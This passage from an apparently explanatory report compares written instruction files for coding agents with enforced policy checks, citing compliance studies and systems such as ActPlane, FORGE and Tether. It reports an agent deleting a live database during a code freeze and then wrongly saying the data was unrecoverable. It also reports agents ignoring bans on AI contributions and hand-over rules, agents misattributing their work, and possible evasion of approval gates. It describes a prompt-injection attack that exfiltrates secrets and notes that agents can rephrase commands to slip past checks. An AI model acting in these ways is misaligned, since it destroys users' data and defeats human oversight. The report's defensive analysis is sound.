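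| "Do not update dependencies without approval" | List of dependencies and record of approvals | Who may approve | Which updates have approval | Yes, if approvals leave a record |
| "Data read from .env must not reach the network" | Operating system events | Which connections count | Which processes have read the file | Only by means of a stricter rule |
| "Always explain your reasoning before changes" | The agent's messages | What counts as an explanation | Whether a message came before the edit | Only that there was a message |
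| "Avoid premature abstraction" | The code | "Premature" | No amount of history is enough | No |

Dependencies are the outside packages a program relies on. Zheng and colleagues classify the norm about them as a single-event norm, because one command can update a package. But the approval comes before that command, so the checker must either store it or look it up.

The .env file usually holds passwords and other secrets. According to Schneider, a monitor cannot determine exactly whether information has flowed by watching a single run, because the answer depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. A monitor can instead cut off the network for any process that has read the file. This stops the process from sending the password over the network, but it also blocks unrelated connections.

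A machine can't check the norm against premature abstraction, even with access to all the code. Whether an abstraction is premature depends largely on which features the team will need next year, and no record contains that. An experienced engineer doesn't know either, but she can make a reasonable guess.

### The release norm, part by part

A program can check only some parts of the running example, "No production release without passing tests and the release manager's approval, except in an emergency".

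A team can identify a production release by the command that deploys to the live system. This works only if every release uses that command. If engineers can also copy files to the server by hand, a check on the deployment command will miss those releases.

"Passing tests" becomes checkable once the team names the test suite, lists any unreliable tests to ignore, and requires a successful run on the exact version to be released. The result does not show whether the tests cover what matters to customers.

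The record of the release manager's approval has to refer to the same version. A program can then confirm that the right person approved the right change, but not that she read it.

"Emergency" is a standard. The team can replace it with a fact, such as whether an incident ticket is open, but that will sometimes misclassify a situation. Alternatively, the team can ask an authorised person to declare an emergency, and the program then checks only that the declaration exists and that the person was authorised to make it. Requiring a declaration is often the best way to handle a standard, because a person still makes the judgement and the program only enforces its consequences.

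### Measuring something else instead

Each of these checks measures a proxy for what the team wants, which is a shop that works after the release. A proxy can be useful even if it is not close to that goal. Sharma had an agent attempt 300 bug fixes while checks derived from each project's conventions gave it feedback. The final version violated none of the rules in 265 cases, but 109 of those (41%) still failed the tests that showed whether the bug was fixed. The checks worked as Sharma designed them, but following conventions about style and tools is little evidence that a repair works, so a manager could not have relied on these checks alone to decide which fixes were ready to release.

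A proxy for a norm can be too strict, too loose or both. Suppose a team replaces "avoid premature abstraction" with a ban on shared functions that fewer than three parts of the program use. The rule wrongly blocks a shared function when two parts need a calculation that must always be the same in both. It also allows a badly conceived function that at least three parts use. An agent might add a pointless third use to pass the check.

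When the wording is unclear, Sharma favours the strict reading, so the tool takes "Use pnpm" as a ban on npm, yarn and bun throughout the repository. Sharma argues that developers can override false blocks or make the instruction more precise, while missed violations go unnoticed and accumulate. This is reasonable for package installers, where a false block wastes a few minutes. It is less convincing for the release norm, because the blocked action may be a fix for a checkout page that is losing sales. Schneider notes the extreme case of a rule that prevents every violation by forbidding everything.

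### Letting a model judge

A team can also have a language model check the parts of a norm that code cannot. Sharma's tool does this for some norms about how the parts of a program should fit together. Of the 788 checks it produced for 12 projects, 695 were ordinary code that examined source files, commands or the program's structure. The other 93 relied on a model.

One such norm, from Microsoft's code editor VS Code, is that code in one component must not use another component's storage keys just to change that other component. Applying it requires working out which data belongs to which component and what the new code is meant to do. The model reads the change and returns a verdict with an explanation. In Sharma's design, these verdicts only produce warnings, while a code-based check on a command can block that command.

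There are good reasons for this caution. Sharma compared a model's judgements with those of human annotators on 384 suspected violations and found that they agreed on 85%. But the annotators considered 83% of the suspected violations real, so a judge that always answered "violation" would have agreed with them 83% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by scoring agreement from 0, the level expected by chance, to 1, which is perfect. The model scored 0.61, which is clearly better than chance but leaves a good deal of disagreement.

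Using a model as judge also makes checks less repeatable. A fixed rule always returns the same answer for the same input, so the team can reproduce and correct its mistakes. A model's answer may change when the team rewords the question or switches models.

Zheng and colleagues ran several enforcement methods on 190 records of agent activity, then repeated the test with a different model. Results for a filter in which a model judged each tool call had a kappa of 0.59 between the two runs, compared with 0.92 for fixed patterns. (The fixed patterns fell short of 1 presumably because the researchers also replaced the model under test and the model that graded the results.)

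Newer models may be much more consistent than older ones. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, cite research in which some older models gave unstable answers to up to half of a set of legal questions, even at temperature zero. In their own experiment, they asked GPT-5 which state's law governed a car accident. It reached the legally correct result every time, whether the applicable law was a rule or a standard, compared with 52% of the time for US federal judges.

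The comparison is less favourable to models than it looks. The standard in the experiment was which state had the "most significant relationship" to the case, but the designers had chosen materials that pointed to one correct answer. Some judges may have used the discretion that a standard allows. The result suggests that a current model can reliably apply a standard when precedents settle what it means, which is a reason to give the model a team's past decisions. It is much weaker evidence that a model can apply a word like "premature", for which there may be no agreed answer.

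A model can also be too consistent. Patel and colleagues asked 26 models and about 250 people for reasonable quantities in 25 situations, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home for repairs. The models' answers broadly matched people's but varied less, and nearly all their answers to the landlord question were 24 hours. This is only weak evidence of rigidity, because the questions included no circumstances that would justify a different answer. Still, a model that decides what counts as an emergency could settle on a fixed limit for a slow checkout page and apply it as strictly in February as in the December holiday shopping season.

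## Written instructions compared with enforced rules

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, when nothing in production was supposed to change. The agent came from Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying it out and posting about it. According to Fortune (2025), the deletion erased data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it acknowledged that it had violated explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it manually.

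Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it was "unacceptable and should never be possible". According to the software company Tessl, Replit apps had used a single database for both development and live customer data. Masad announced that Replit would separate the two automatically, improve its tools for restoring data, and add a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. NDTV reported that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

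None of these measures is a more strongly worded instruction. With separate databases, an agent working in development cannot delete live data, regardless of what its instructions say or whether it follows them.

### Guidance and enforcement

A written instruction works by making the model more likely to make some requests and less likely to make others. It can fail if the harness never loads the text, if the text drops out of the context during a long session, or if the task or the model's training outweighs it. The agent told Lemkin it had panicked, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, so any of these could have happened in his case.

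An enforced rule applies to what the model has requested or produced, so it takes effect regardless of what the model has read, provided that the action passes through the check and the rule describes the right actions. An agent may follow a written instruction nine times and miss it the tenth, with nothing to alert the team, whereas a faulty rule in code is wrong every time.

### How often agents follow their files

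Voria and colleagues looked for evidence of compliance in real projects. They collected 621 versions of instruction files from 268 public repositories and matched them with 6,541 commits that Copilot, Claude Code or Codex had made while those versions were in force. Most of the instructions dropped out before the researchers could test them:

| Requirement, added to those above it | Instructions left |
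|---|---|
| Extracted from the files | 14,902 |
| States its demand explicitly | 10,324 |
| Asks for a concrete action | 8,726 |
| Leaves evidence in the files | 6,552 |
| Has an acceptable checking script | 4,123 |
| Applies to at least one commit | 2,053 |

For each instruction, a language model wrote ten candidate checking scripts and invented ten pairs of commits, each pair containing one commit that complied and one that did not. The researchers accepted a script if it handled at least two pairs correctly and another script succeeded on most of the same pairs.

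The mean compliance rate for the 2,053 instructions was 59.8%, but the median was 100%. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every commit that the researchers checked, 37.3% in none, and 8.3% in some. This suggests that spot-checking a few instructions does not show a team whether agents follow the rest.

Scores split between 0% and 100% partly because some instructions applied to very few commits. About a quarter applied to only one, so their score had to be 0% or 100%. But among instructions that applied to at least five commits, 86.2% still scored 0% or 100%.

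Faulty scripts are a more serious problem. One of the researchers reviewed 94 accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71.3%) faithfully checked their instruction. The most common error was to treat an example in the file as a requirement, so that a script might demand one particular file name. Such a script can fail every commit, however well the agent followed the instruction. Many others were lenient, and 62.3% of all accepted scripts reported compliance when given a commit with no relevant files. The researchers filtered out commits with the wrong file types, but this would not catch every irrelevant one. The first error pushes scores towards 0% and the second pushes them towards 100%, so some of the instructions that agents seemed never to follow may have had faulty scripts.

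Agents followed instructions about testing less often (49.2%) than instructions about code details (63.6%), and the difference remained when the researchers excluded instructions with little evidence. Copilot scored 66.0% and Claude Code 52.2%, although their files may have contained different kinds of instructions.

The study also has no comparison with agents that lacked the instruction. An agent told to use a common naming style might have used it without being told.

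### The effect of a single line

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested an instruction that no agent would follow by accident. The file told Claude Code to begin every function (a named block of code) that it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Across 1,650 sessions, no model added the comment when the file was absent. When the instruction was at the top of a 250-line file, Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 67.7% of functions. The instruction had a clear effect, but the agent still left a trivial comment out of about a third of functions.

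McMillan then varied features of the files that practitioners often worry about:

| Feature | Versions compared | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25 to 500 lines | 60.0% to 67.7% |
| Position of the instruction | Top to bottom, in five steps | 61.8% to 67.7% |
| Number of files | One file, two files, or two plus files for individual folders | 61.7% to 68.2% |
| A second file that contradicts the instruction | Absent or present | 63.7% and 64.1% |

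None of these differences was statistically detectable. For length and contradiction, a further analysis gave positive evidence that the effect was absent or very small. For position and the number of files, the study could only rule out effects larger than about six percentage points. The contradictory file banned comments inside functions in general, but a line that named "@tracked" might have had more effect. The result also does not cover files of several thousand lines.

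The task mattered more. The agent added the comment to 71.3% of functions when it built an analytics page, but to 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar.

Compliance also fell as sessions went on, with the odds of compliance dropping by an average of 5.6% with each further function. At that rate, an agent that started at 70% compliance would be down to about 57% ten functions later. The decline varied a lot, though. It was steep on the analytics page, but there was no overall downward trend when agents added a login system. In half of the sessions with an omission, the first came by the fourth function. McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data and had not planned to test for it, so it needs replication.

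Agents don't reliably follow an instruction even after acknowledging it. In about one session in ten, the agent explicitly acknowledged the instruction, but it still omitted the comment from 28% of the functions in those sessions.

### Rules that tell an agent to stop

Following the comment took the agent a little extra work, but many important norms require restraint, such as leaving a database alone or waiting for a person. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, compared both types of norm using rules that open-source projects have written for AI-generated contributions. They gave four agents 106 real software problems from 49 repositories and asked for a fix to each, with commits and a description for the project's reviewers.

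Each test focused on one rule. The researchers first ran the agents unaided. In other runs, they quoted the rule in the file that the agent loads automatically. They also tried sending one message to an agent that had broken the rule, naming the violated clause and asking for a correction. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance rates among the four agents.

| What the rule requires | Unaided | Rule quoted | After one correction |
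|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to contribute, because the project bans AI work | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Hand a step over to a person | 0% | No estimate | 0–33% |

The unaided zeros mostly reflect rules that the agents never saw. In runs where the harness did not load the rule automatically, agents opened the file containing it in only 12 of 347 cases. The other columns are more worrying. Even with the ban quoted in a file that they had loaded, three of the agents never refused, and the one running GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs. After being told to withdraw its contribution, the agent running Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7 of 30 runs and the GPT-5.5 agent in none. (The paper's abstract states that agents never refused under any condition, which overlooks these few cases.)

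The figures for handing over are very uncertain because each agent had only nine or ten usable runs. Zero out of nine is compatible with a true rate of up to about a third.

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions that extend their work and resist those that undo it. They suspect that training rewards agents for finishing tasks and never for stopping, but did not test this. An agent that puts its user's request for a fix above a text in the repository is not obviously malfunctioning. The study also treated a prepared contribution as a submitted one, although in practice the user could still decide not to send it. Neither point helps a project that wants its ban to hold, and for such rules the researchers recommend controls outside the agent, such as a required human review or a check that blocks the merge.

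The requirement for the release manager's approval is a rule of this kind. After an agent has fixed the checkout page and seen the tests pass, it must stop before running the final command, and these agents did worst at this step.

Agents running GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, a rival company's model. Further instructions could not fix these incorrect disclosures. The harness already has the name of the model it is running, so it could add that name itself instead of relying on the model.

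### Better results without obedience

Teams often judge an instruction file by whether the agent does better work with it, which is a separate question from whether the agent follows the instructions.

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured only whether a coding agent fixed bugs. They collected 679 instruction files from GitHub and ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on bugs from a standard benchmark. For the main comparison they kept 58 bugs that the agent had fixed once or twice in three trial runs, since instructions could hardly affect bugs that it always or never fixed. The agent fixed 50.0% of these bugs without instructions, 63.8% with expert-written instructions, and the same share with instruction files drawn at random from other projects. Instructions for the wrong kind of programming did about as well as those for the right kind.

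The researchers suggest that any set of instructions puts the model into a more careful way of working. The evidence for this is weak:

- The rise from 50.0% to 63.8% amounts to eight more bugs out of 58, and none of the seven sets of instructions was significantly better than no instructions.
- The researchers point out that all seven beat the 50.0% baseline, which would be unlikely by chance. But all seven share that baseline, so one unlucky set of runs without instructions could make every one of them look good.
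- In a second experiment on the same bugs, the agent fixed 60.3% without instructions, averaged over three rounds. Against that figure, the gain from the best instructions shrinks to 3.5 percentage points, and four of the seven sets do worse than none.

The paper's title comes from another experiment, in which the researchers removed 18 expert-written instructions one at a time and tested the agent on 35 bugs. Removing any one of three prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", lowered performance by more than five percentage points. Removing any one of four positive directives, such as following the existing code style, raised it by more than five points. The other 11 instructions made little difference. The pattern disappears if the threshold is ten points, and the only individual result that was statistically significant would not remain so after correcting for testing 18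 instructions.

Evidence that prohibitions help agents fix bugs would not show that agents obey them. A ban on unrelated changes keeps the agent on its task, whereas the bans Yang and colleagues studied required it to abandon the task. A team may also want agents to follow its code style even if they fix slightly fewer bugs as a result.

Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between following instructions and solving problems in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. According to Voria and colleagues' summary, agents used tools named in an instruction file far more often than tools it did not name. But their success at fixing problems rose only slightly with files written by developers and fell slightly with files written by a language model, while costs rose about 20%.

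### Checks outside the model

The best direct comparison of instructions and checks comes from Sharma, whose tool turns instruction files into checks. Microsoft's instructions for VS Code, for example, forbid the command "npm run compile", which is normal in many other projects. When an agent tries to run it, the tool blocks it and returns the rule and the approved alternative.

In the test on 300 bug fixes, agents complied with their project's conventions 88.3% of the time with these checks and 67.0% with written instructions alone. With a third method, in which a language model reviewed the work and gave feedback, they complied only 50.3% of the time. The checks' feedback also cost less than a third as much as the model's. These figures come from the paper that introduces the tool, and they concern the kind of conventions it was built to check. Agents still failed to comply 11.7% of the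 time with the checks, since feedback leaves the repair to the agent. A gate that blocked the work until every check passed would have stopped those violations too, but some fixes would have been left unfinished.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zoro*, tested a system that is only partly outside the model. It works as follows:

1. The coding agent writes a plan for its task.
2. A language model attaches the relevant rules to each step of the plan.
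3. As the agent finishes a step, it has to submit evidence that it followed each strict rule, such as the lines of code concerned or the result of a test.
4. If evidence is missing, a program refuses to mark the step as complete and lists the rules that still need it.

Two software engineers graded 36 sessions. Agents followed 51% of the rules when these were only in an instruction file and 80% with the full system. They followed 68% when the rules were attached to the plan but no evidence was required, so much of the gain came from showing the agent an instruction when it applied. Showing an instruction is still guidance rather than enforcement, and the result fits McMillan's finding that compliance tends to slip during a session.

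The improvement was largest for rules about how to work, such as asking before a destructive action, where compliance rose from 35% to 87%. For rules about the code itself, it rose from 59% to 75%. Ma and colleagues explain that agents can copy coding conventions from the existing code but can't learn from it that they should ask first. The study is small, with nine tasks in two applications that the researchers built for it. The agent also supplies its own evidence, so a production database would need stronger protection.

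### What written guidance does better

Written guidance can cover norms that no program can check. A team that relied only on enforced rules would have to drop the naming norm "as descriptive as possible, within reason" or replace it with a cruder rule, like a minimum name length.

A written instruction also takes less work to write and change than a check, which someone has to program, test and maintain. The effect of instructions on the cost and speed of running agents is less clear. Gloaguen and colleagues found that instruction files made agents more expensive to run, but Voria and colleagues cite a study by Lulla and colleagues in which the files were associated with 28.6% shorter running times. McMillan's single line raised compliance from zero to about two thirds, which is worth the effort if a lapse means one badly named variable.

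Guidance also lets an agent use judgement. If the file says to keep changes small because reviewers miss errors in large ones, an agent can still make a large change when a bug affects twenty files. A hard limit of ten files would block the fix or lead the agent to split it into pieces that do not work on their own.

The Replit case shows another use for written documentation. According to Lemkin's company, SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backing up and restoring data. This may be why it wrongly told Lemkin that he could not recover his database. Separate databases would have prevented the deletion, but once it had happened, the agent needed accurate documentation.

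Enforced rules also work better when they are written down. An agent that knows about the approval gate can request approval while the tests are still running. Otherwise, it discovers the gate only when its release fails, and it may spend its next few tool calls looking for a way around it.

### Which norms need enforcement

A team can decide by asking four questions about each norm.

1. **Could the team live with a single breach?** If one breach could destroy data, expose secrets or take down the shop, even a high compliance rate is not enough. An agent that follows an instruction 99% of the time, and faces the same choice on 100 separate occasions, has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once.
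2. **Does the norm require the agent to stop, hand over or abandon its work?** The results on contribution rules are a reason to enforce such norms even if the agent has behaved well so far.
3. **Can a program check it without too many false blocks?** If not, and a breach would be serious, the team can withhold the access that makes the breach possible or require a person's approval.
4. **Do small breaches add up?** Suppose agents install packages 500 times a year, use the wrong installer 30% of the time, and cost someone ten minutes with each mistake. That comes to 25 hours a year, so a check that takes two hours to write is worthwhile, even though no single mistake matters.

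Here is how the answers might look for some familiar norms:

| Norm | Result of one breach | Can a program check it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes to live data during a freeze | Possibly permanent loss | Yes | Enforce it by withdrawing write access |
| The release manager approves every release | A broken shop | Yes, if approvals leave a record | Enforce it |
| "Use pnpm" | Ten lost minutes | Yes | Enforce it if agents often get it wrong |
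| Names "as descriptive as possible, within reason" | A confusing name | No | Write it down, with examples |
| "Avoid premature abstraction" | Code that someone must later rewrite | No | Write it down and have a person review the code |

The release norm's tests and approval both need enforcement, because a bad release can cost sales within minutes and an agent waiting for approval has to stop just before finishing. For the emergency exception, the team can describe typical emergencies in the instruction file so that the agent knows when to alert someone. Only an authorised person should be able to declare an emergency, because an agent trying to finish its task could use one as an easy excuse.

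## How a policy engine decides on an agent's action

Once a team has decided which norms to enforce, a policy engine applies them to every action that passes through it. In general form, the engine computes a function:

```
decide(agent, action, target, context, history) → allow, ask or deny
```

For an agent that wants to release its repair to the checkout page, the inputs might look like this:

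| Input | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Who makes the request, and for whom | A coding agent working for an engineer on the shop team |
| Action | What the agent wants to do | Deploy a new version |
| Target | What the action would affect | The shop's production server |
| Context | Relevant facts at that moment | It is 27 December, and nobody has declared an emergency |
| History | What has happened so far | The tests passed, and nobody has edited the code since |

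If the policy engine returns "allow", the harness performs the action. If it returns "deny", the harness blocks the action. If it returns "ask", the action waits until a person decides. TechTarget suggests human review for actions with a large financial, legal or customer-facing impact.

### When two rules disagree

More than one rule can apply to the same action, so the engine needs a way to combine their answers. A cautious method is to let the strictest answer win:

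1. If any rule that applies returns "deny", the engine denies the action.
2. Otherwise, if any returns "ask", the engine asks a person.
3. Otherwise, if at least one returns "allow", the engine allows the action.
4. If no rule applies, the engine denies the action.

Suppose one of the shop's rules allows agents to deploy any version that has passed its tests, while another denies all deployments between 22 December and 5 January. On 27 December, an agent asks to deploy a tested version. Both rules apply, and the engine denies the request because the deny rule overrides the allow rule, regardless of which comes first in the file or which the team wrote more recently.

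If a team adds a separate rule that allows deployments in an emergency, the holiday rule will still deny them. The team has to write the exception into the holiday rule, so that it denies deployments between those dates unless an authorised person has declared an emergency.

Denying whatever no rule covers prevents some missed violations, but it causes false blocks until the team has written a rule for every harmless thing an agent does. That is a lot of rules if the agent can run any command on a computer. Two research systems therefore leave this default to the people who deploy them. One is FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. The other comes from Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, and its main test policy allows whatever no rule covers. In both systems a denial overrides a permission,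 and neither has an "ask" answer. (What should happen when the engine fails to answer at all is a separate decision.)

### Remembering whether the tests have passed

To enforce "no commit without passing tests", the engine only has to remember whether the code is "tested" or "untested". It can keep this in a single flag, which a passing test run sets and any later edit to the source code clears. A commit needs the flag. Here is what happens if the agent edits the code again after testing it:

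| Step | What the agent does | Flag afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrects the price calculation | Clear | Allow |
| 2 | Runs the tests, which pass | Set | Allow |
| 3 | Rewords an error message | Clear | Allow |
| 4 | Requests a commit | Clear | Deny |

The engine refuses the commit even though the new error message probably broke nothing, because it cannot distinguish a harmless edit from a harmful one. The agent only has to run the tests again to get its commit through.

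The team also has to decide what a failed run does to the flag. An unreliable test can fail on code that passed a minute earlier. Clearing the flag after such a failure blocks a good commit, but keeping it may let a real fault through. Either way, an agent can repeat the run until the test passes.

### The rule in two languages

Open Policy Agent's rules are written in a language called Rego. A Rego rule for commits to the shop's code could look like this:

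```rego
package shop.commits

default decision := "deny"

decision := "allow" if {
    input.action == "commit"
    input.repository == "shop"
    input.tests_current
}
```

- `package shop.commits` gives this group of rules a name, which the harness uses when it requests a decision.
- `default decision := "deny"` sets the answer for requests that no rule allows.
- `decision := "allow" if {` starts a rule that changes the answer to "allow" if every condition before the closing bracket holds.
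- `input.action == "commit"` requires the action to be a commit. The word `input` refers to the record that the harness sends with each request.
- `input.repository == "shop"` limits the permission to the shop's code.
- `input.tests_current` requires the flag to be set. If the harness leaves the flag out of the record, the condition fails and the answer stays "deny".
- `}` ends the rule.

The rule only reads the flag, so another program has to watch for edits and test runs, update the flag and include it in the request. If that program misses an edit, the engine will allow an untested commit.

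ActPlane, the enforcement system that Zheng and colleagues built, tracks the history itself, so one rule can express the whole state machine. The version below adapts an example from their paper to a shop that uses Codex as its agent and pytest to run its tests:

```
source AGENT = exec "codex"

rule tests-before-commit:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT
  unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
  since write "src/**"
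  because "Code changed since the last passing test run.
           Run pytest, then commit again."
```

- `source AGENT = exec "codex"` puts the label AGENT on the running Codex program. The label passes to every program that Codex starts, and to every program that those start.
- `rule tests-before-commit:` names the rule.
- `kill exec "git" "commit"` tells ActPlane to end any process that runs git, the version control program, with the argument "commit". A rule can also use `block`, which refuses an operation before it happens, or `notify`, which only sends the agent a message.
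- `if AGENT` limits the rule to processes with the label, so engineers can still commit as they like.
- `unless after exec "pytest" exits 0` makes an exception if pytest has run and ended with exit code 0, which means that the tests passed.
- `since write "src/**"` cancels the exception as soon as anything changes a file in the `src` folder.
- `because` and the text after it supply the explanation that the agent receives.

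This rule is looser than "run the full test suite before committing", because running pytest on a single test file also satisfies it. The team could fix this by writing a script that runs the full suite and naming that script in the rule.

An agent can add ActPlane rules for itself and for agents it starts, but it cannot remove or weaken rules the team loaded before it began work.

### Where the check runs

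The Rego rule would typically run between the tool call and its execution, while the ActPlane rule runs in the operating system. A team can also place checks further along the route to production:

| Where the check runs | What it can observe | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| In the harness, before a tool call | The tool and its arguments, such as the text of a command | What a script does once it is running |
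| At a tool gateway, a server through which agents reach shared tools | Every request to those tools, whichever agent sends it | Work on the agent's own machine, and services that the agent can reach directly |
| In the operating system | Programs starting, files changing and network connections opening, whatever caused them | What a text means, and what happens inside a remote service |
| In automated tests before merging | The full content of a proposed change, whoever wrote it | How the author produced it, and actions that leave no change to merge, such as deleting a database |
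| On the deployment server | The exact version up for release, with the records of its tests and approval | Everything that happens before the release, and releases by another route |

An early check gives the agent a quick answer, and a late check can catch what the early one missed. For the release norm, the deployment server matters most because the team can give production credentials to that server alone. Then an agent that evades every check on its own machine still cannot release anything.

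To compare checks in the operating system with checks on tool calls, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from real instruction files and produced five recordings of agent work for each. The agent complied in two recordings and broke the rule in the other three, once through a direct tool call, once through a script it had written, and once through a helper file that looked harmless. The researchers replayed each recording, let the agent continue for a few steps, and counted the result as correct if a compliant agent could carry on undisturbed or a violating agent changed course.

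ActPlane got 75.8% of the 190 recordings right, compared with 45.3% to 48.9% for three kinds of tool-call check. Two thirds of the violations were indirect, and all the systems did about equally well on the direct ones, so the gain would be smaller for a team whose agents rarely run scripts.

ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 compliant recordings, while the checks on tool calls did so in 24 to 28. Ordinary work would probably cause fewer false alarms, because the researchers designed these recordings to come close to a violation.

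Checking the rules adds little time. With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% to the time needed to replay an agent's tool calls. It added 6.5% to the time needed to build the Linux kernel, which starts many processes, and at most 8.4% with 100 rules. No rule was broken in these measurements, so they exclude the time an agent spends recovering from a refusal.

In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues gave an agent 361 workplace tasks that tempted it to do something unsafe, such as leaking a password. Without ActPlane, the agent acted unsafely in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. In the other 28, which the operating system missed, the harm lay in the wording of a message, the content of a file or a change inside a separate service. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it.

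### Why the origin of data matters

To apply some rules, the engine needs to know more than the order of events. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website. It then copies a confidential list of the company's servers into the same file and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but the engine should allow only the first.

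A rule about order could ban all uploads after the agent has accessed the confidential list, but this would also block unrelated uploads. Tether instead attaches a label to each file. When the agent copies the list into the report, the report also gets the label "sensitive", and the label would follow the data through any number of temporary files. The engine can then block uploads of the report and allow the rest.

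FORGE applies the same idea to messages, tool calls and their results. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary, but someone has planted an instruction in the document to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads a confidential file and tries to send it. The tool call "send an email" doesn't reveal the problem on its own, because the agent uses the same tool to send harmless emails.

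Palumbo and colleagues write their rules in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. With simplified names, the rules for this case are:

```
Untrusted(x) :- ReadsOutsideText(x).
Untrusted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Untrusted(y).
Secret(x)    :- ReadsSecretFile(x).
Secret(x)    :- DependsOn(x, y), Secret(y).
Deny(x)      :- EmailsOutsider(x), Untrusted(x), Secret(x).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". Line by line, the rules mean:

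1. An event is untrusted if it reads text from outside the company.
2. An event is also untrusted if it depends on an untrusted event. Since this rule refers to itself, it covers chains of any length.
3. An event is secret if it reads a secret file.
4. An event is also secret if it depends on a secret event.
5. The engine denies an email to an outsider if the email is both untrusted and secret.

The policy engine still allows an email that depends only on the supplier's document or only on the secret file. A team that wants to block emails that depend only on the secret file needs another rule.

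FORGE cannot see which inputs influenced a model's message, so it assumes that each message depends on everything in the model's context. Within a single conversation, tracking what a message depends on is therefore almost the same as tracking what came before it. The distinction is more useful when several agents work at once, because a secret that one agent reads does not block an unrelated email from another.

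FORGE can also enforce ordinary business rules. Palumbo and colleagues tested it on simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer, with rules such as when a customer may cancel a booking. In an earlier version of their paper, they chose six tasks to represent different kinds of violation and ran each five times with each of three models. Agents that had the company's policy only in their prompt passed 52 of 90 trials, while agents that FORGE controlled passed 88, even though they had no written policy.

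The gains on the full benchmark are much smaller. For the current version, the researchers ran all 164 airline and retail tasks four times with each of three models, and this time every agent had the written policy. FORGE raised the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The six selected tasks show how much enforcement can help where agents often break the rules, but a company should not expect as large an improvement across all its work.

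FORGE usually decided in less than a millisecond in these tests, and the typical task took less than 7% longer. Rules about origin can reduce an agent's usefulness more than this delay does. One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents with planted instructions, and combined FORGE with a simple defence that repeats the user's request to the model. Attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time with FORGE and 14.1% without it. But when there was no attack, agents completed 62.5% of their tasks with FORGE and 83.7% without it. Part of this loss probably comes from the assumption that every message depends on the whole conversation.

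### Explaining a refusal to the agent

An operating system usually refuses an action with a bare error such as "operation not permitted". An agent cannot tell from this error whether it has broken a rule or run into a technical fault, so it may reasonably try to do the same thing another way.

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane with and without its explanations. After ActPlane detected a violation, agents went on to comply in 86 of 88 cases with explanations and 27 of 86 without.

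A useful refusal states which condition is unmet and what the agent may do next. The message in the ActPlane rule above, for example, states that the code has changed since the last passing test run and tells the agent to run pytest. If the agent cannot meet the condition itself, as with the release manager's approval, the message should name the person to contact.

Palumbo and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code. One of their rules blocks `git push`, the command that publishes code to a shared repository, until a security scan has passed after every edit. The demonstration goes as follows:

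1. The agent adds a search function that inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a database query, a mistake that lets attackers run their own queries.
2. The ordinary tests pass, because none of them checks for this.
3. The agent tries to publish the code. FORGE refuses, reports that no scan has covered the edit, and suggests running one.
4. The scan finds the flaw. The agent repairs the code, runs the scan again and publishes.

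FORGE only required a scan and gave the agent instructions for getting one; it had no built-in knowledge of databases. A second rule blocks further editing once more than 1,000 lines of changes have not been scanned, so the agent finds problems before building much on top of them.

Explanations can also pass an engine's mistakes on to the agent. ActPlane disturbed 18 compliant recordings with explanations but only one without them, probably because many of its rules only send messages, and a mistaken message does no harm if the agent never receives it.

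Explaining a refusal could also help a manipulated agent find a way around the rule. Sistla and colleagues assume that an attacker already knows the whole policy, which is a sensible standard for any rule that protects something important. Even so, a refusal does not need to describe how the check works, because an agent that learns that a check looks for the words "git commit" may phrase the command differently.

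### What a fixed rule guarantees

A rule in ordinary code always gives the same decision for the same request, facts and history, which makes its mistakes easier to correct. Zheng and colleagues had a language model revise the rules behind ActPlane's 28 missed violations, and the new rules caught 26 of them. This shows that the rules were easy to repair, but they may not catch new violations as well, because the model had seen those 28 cases.

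A rule loses this guarantee if it relies on a language model. FORGE allows such rules. In one, a model judges whether a reply about someone's availability reveals private reasons, such as a doctor's appointment. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the model could miss a cleverly worded reply.

Tether provides stronger guarantees about the engine itself. Sistla and colleagues wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved that it has these properties:

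- Adding a permissive rule never cancels a denial.
- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- A denied action leaves the engine's record of labels and privileges unchanged.

Seven properties of the test policy were also proved to hold for action sequences of any length. One is that secret data never reaches an agent that starts without any.

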